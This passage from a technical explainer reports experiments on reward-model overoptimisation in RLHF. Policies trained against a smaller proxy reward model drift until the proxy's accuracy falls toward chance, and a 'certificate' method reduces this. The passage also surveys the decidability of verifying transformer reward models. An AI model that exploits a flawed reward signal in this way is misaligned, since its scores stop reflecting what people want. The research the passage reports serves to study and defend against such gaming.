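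To test this, the researchers used a "gold" model in place of human judgement. They used its labels to train a smaller reward model, trained policies against the smaller model, and then evaluated the policies' answers with the gold model. The table shows how often the gold model rated a policy's answer above one written by a person.

| Task | Policy | Before training | Standard training | With the certificate |
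|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising posts | Pythia, 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summarising posts | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summarising posts | Pythia, 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Summarising posts | Qwen2.5, 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Following instructions | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Following instructions | Qwen2.5, 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

On the instruction-following task, standard training made both policies worse than when they started, while the certificate method improved them. The certificate method had the best result in five of the six settings, even when compared with three other defences. In the sixth, a method that changes how the reward model is trained did best, with 78.3%. The certificate method barely increased the running time, because the algorithm already computes h when it scores a response.

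The experiments also show the effect of selection. As the policy moved away from its starting point under standard training, the smaller reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50%, which is chance. With the certificate method it stayed around 60%, which is still poor. When the researchers made the penalty for drifting very small, the certificate method didn't prevent a collapse either. They also chose the settings for every method by checking results against the gold model, but a developer has no gold model for what people want.

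The certificate covers only changes to the head, because its proof holds the layers beneath fixed. A finished reward model's weights don't change, so Δ measures how different the head could have been without reversing this update. This is useful because the head that training produces depends partly on chance. Ono and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, changing all the weights can reverse the sign at the same distance or a smaller one. In their tests, Δ had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the sign stayed the same under random changes to the whole model. Δ is therefore good for ranking responses by fragility, though it doesn't certify them against such changes.

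### What an algorithm can decide

The guarantees so far leave out some changes or some failures. An engineer might prefer a program that takes any reward model and determines whether any text would make it fail. If reward models could be arbitrary programs, the engineer's program could not exist. A reward model could start an unrelated calculation and reverse its preference only if that calculation finished. Predicting its behaviour would then require determining whether any given calculation ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this.

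A scalar reward model is a more limited kind of program, because it does a fixed amount of work on each text and then stops. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, worked out how far this helps. They studied transformers that read a text once and return a number, as a scalar reward model does, and considered the problem of deciding whether any text produces a chosen output. An engineer could use a solution to find out whether any text scores above 5, for example. They found that the answer depends on the arithmetic and on the length of the texts:

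- If texts can have any length and the arithmetic is idealised, the problem is undecidable for some classes of transformer. Sälzer and colleagues prove this by building transformers that accept a text only if it describes a solution to a tiling puzzle, and no algorithm can solve all such puzzles.
- If texts have a maximum length, the problem is decidable. For the same classes of transformer it is NP-complete, provided that the size of the problem grows in step with the maximum length. Anyone can quickly check a text that someone else has found, but there is no known efficient way to find one in every case.
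- If the network stores each number in a fixed number of bits, as real computers do, the problem is decidable even without a maximum length. In the worst case, though, the time required grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.

A deployed reward model has fixed weights, a fixed number format and a maximum input length, so its behaviour is decidable in principle. A program could score every possible text, but at a billion texts a second, the 10^50 texts of ten tokens alone would take about 3 × 10^33 years. A generative judge with no limit on output length is closer to an arbitrary program, but developers always set a limit, so its behaviour is also decidable in principle.

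These results concern the hardest cases in a class of networks, and a particular network may be easy to verify. They also concern complete methods, which always return the right answer. Brau and colleagues note that complete verification is NP-complete even for simple networks without attention, so current verifiers solve an easier problem and sometimes return "unknown". An "unknown" result doesn't mean the network is unstable.

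Developers can also make verification easier by changing the network. In figures that Zargarbashi and colleagues compiled, a two-billion-parameter image classifier built to have a known Lipschitz constant was correct and certified on 41.2% of images, using one run per image. Smoothing an ordinary network reached 56.1% for input changes of about the same size, but needed 2,000 runs per image, and its certificates hold only with a stated confidence.
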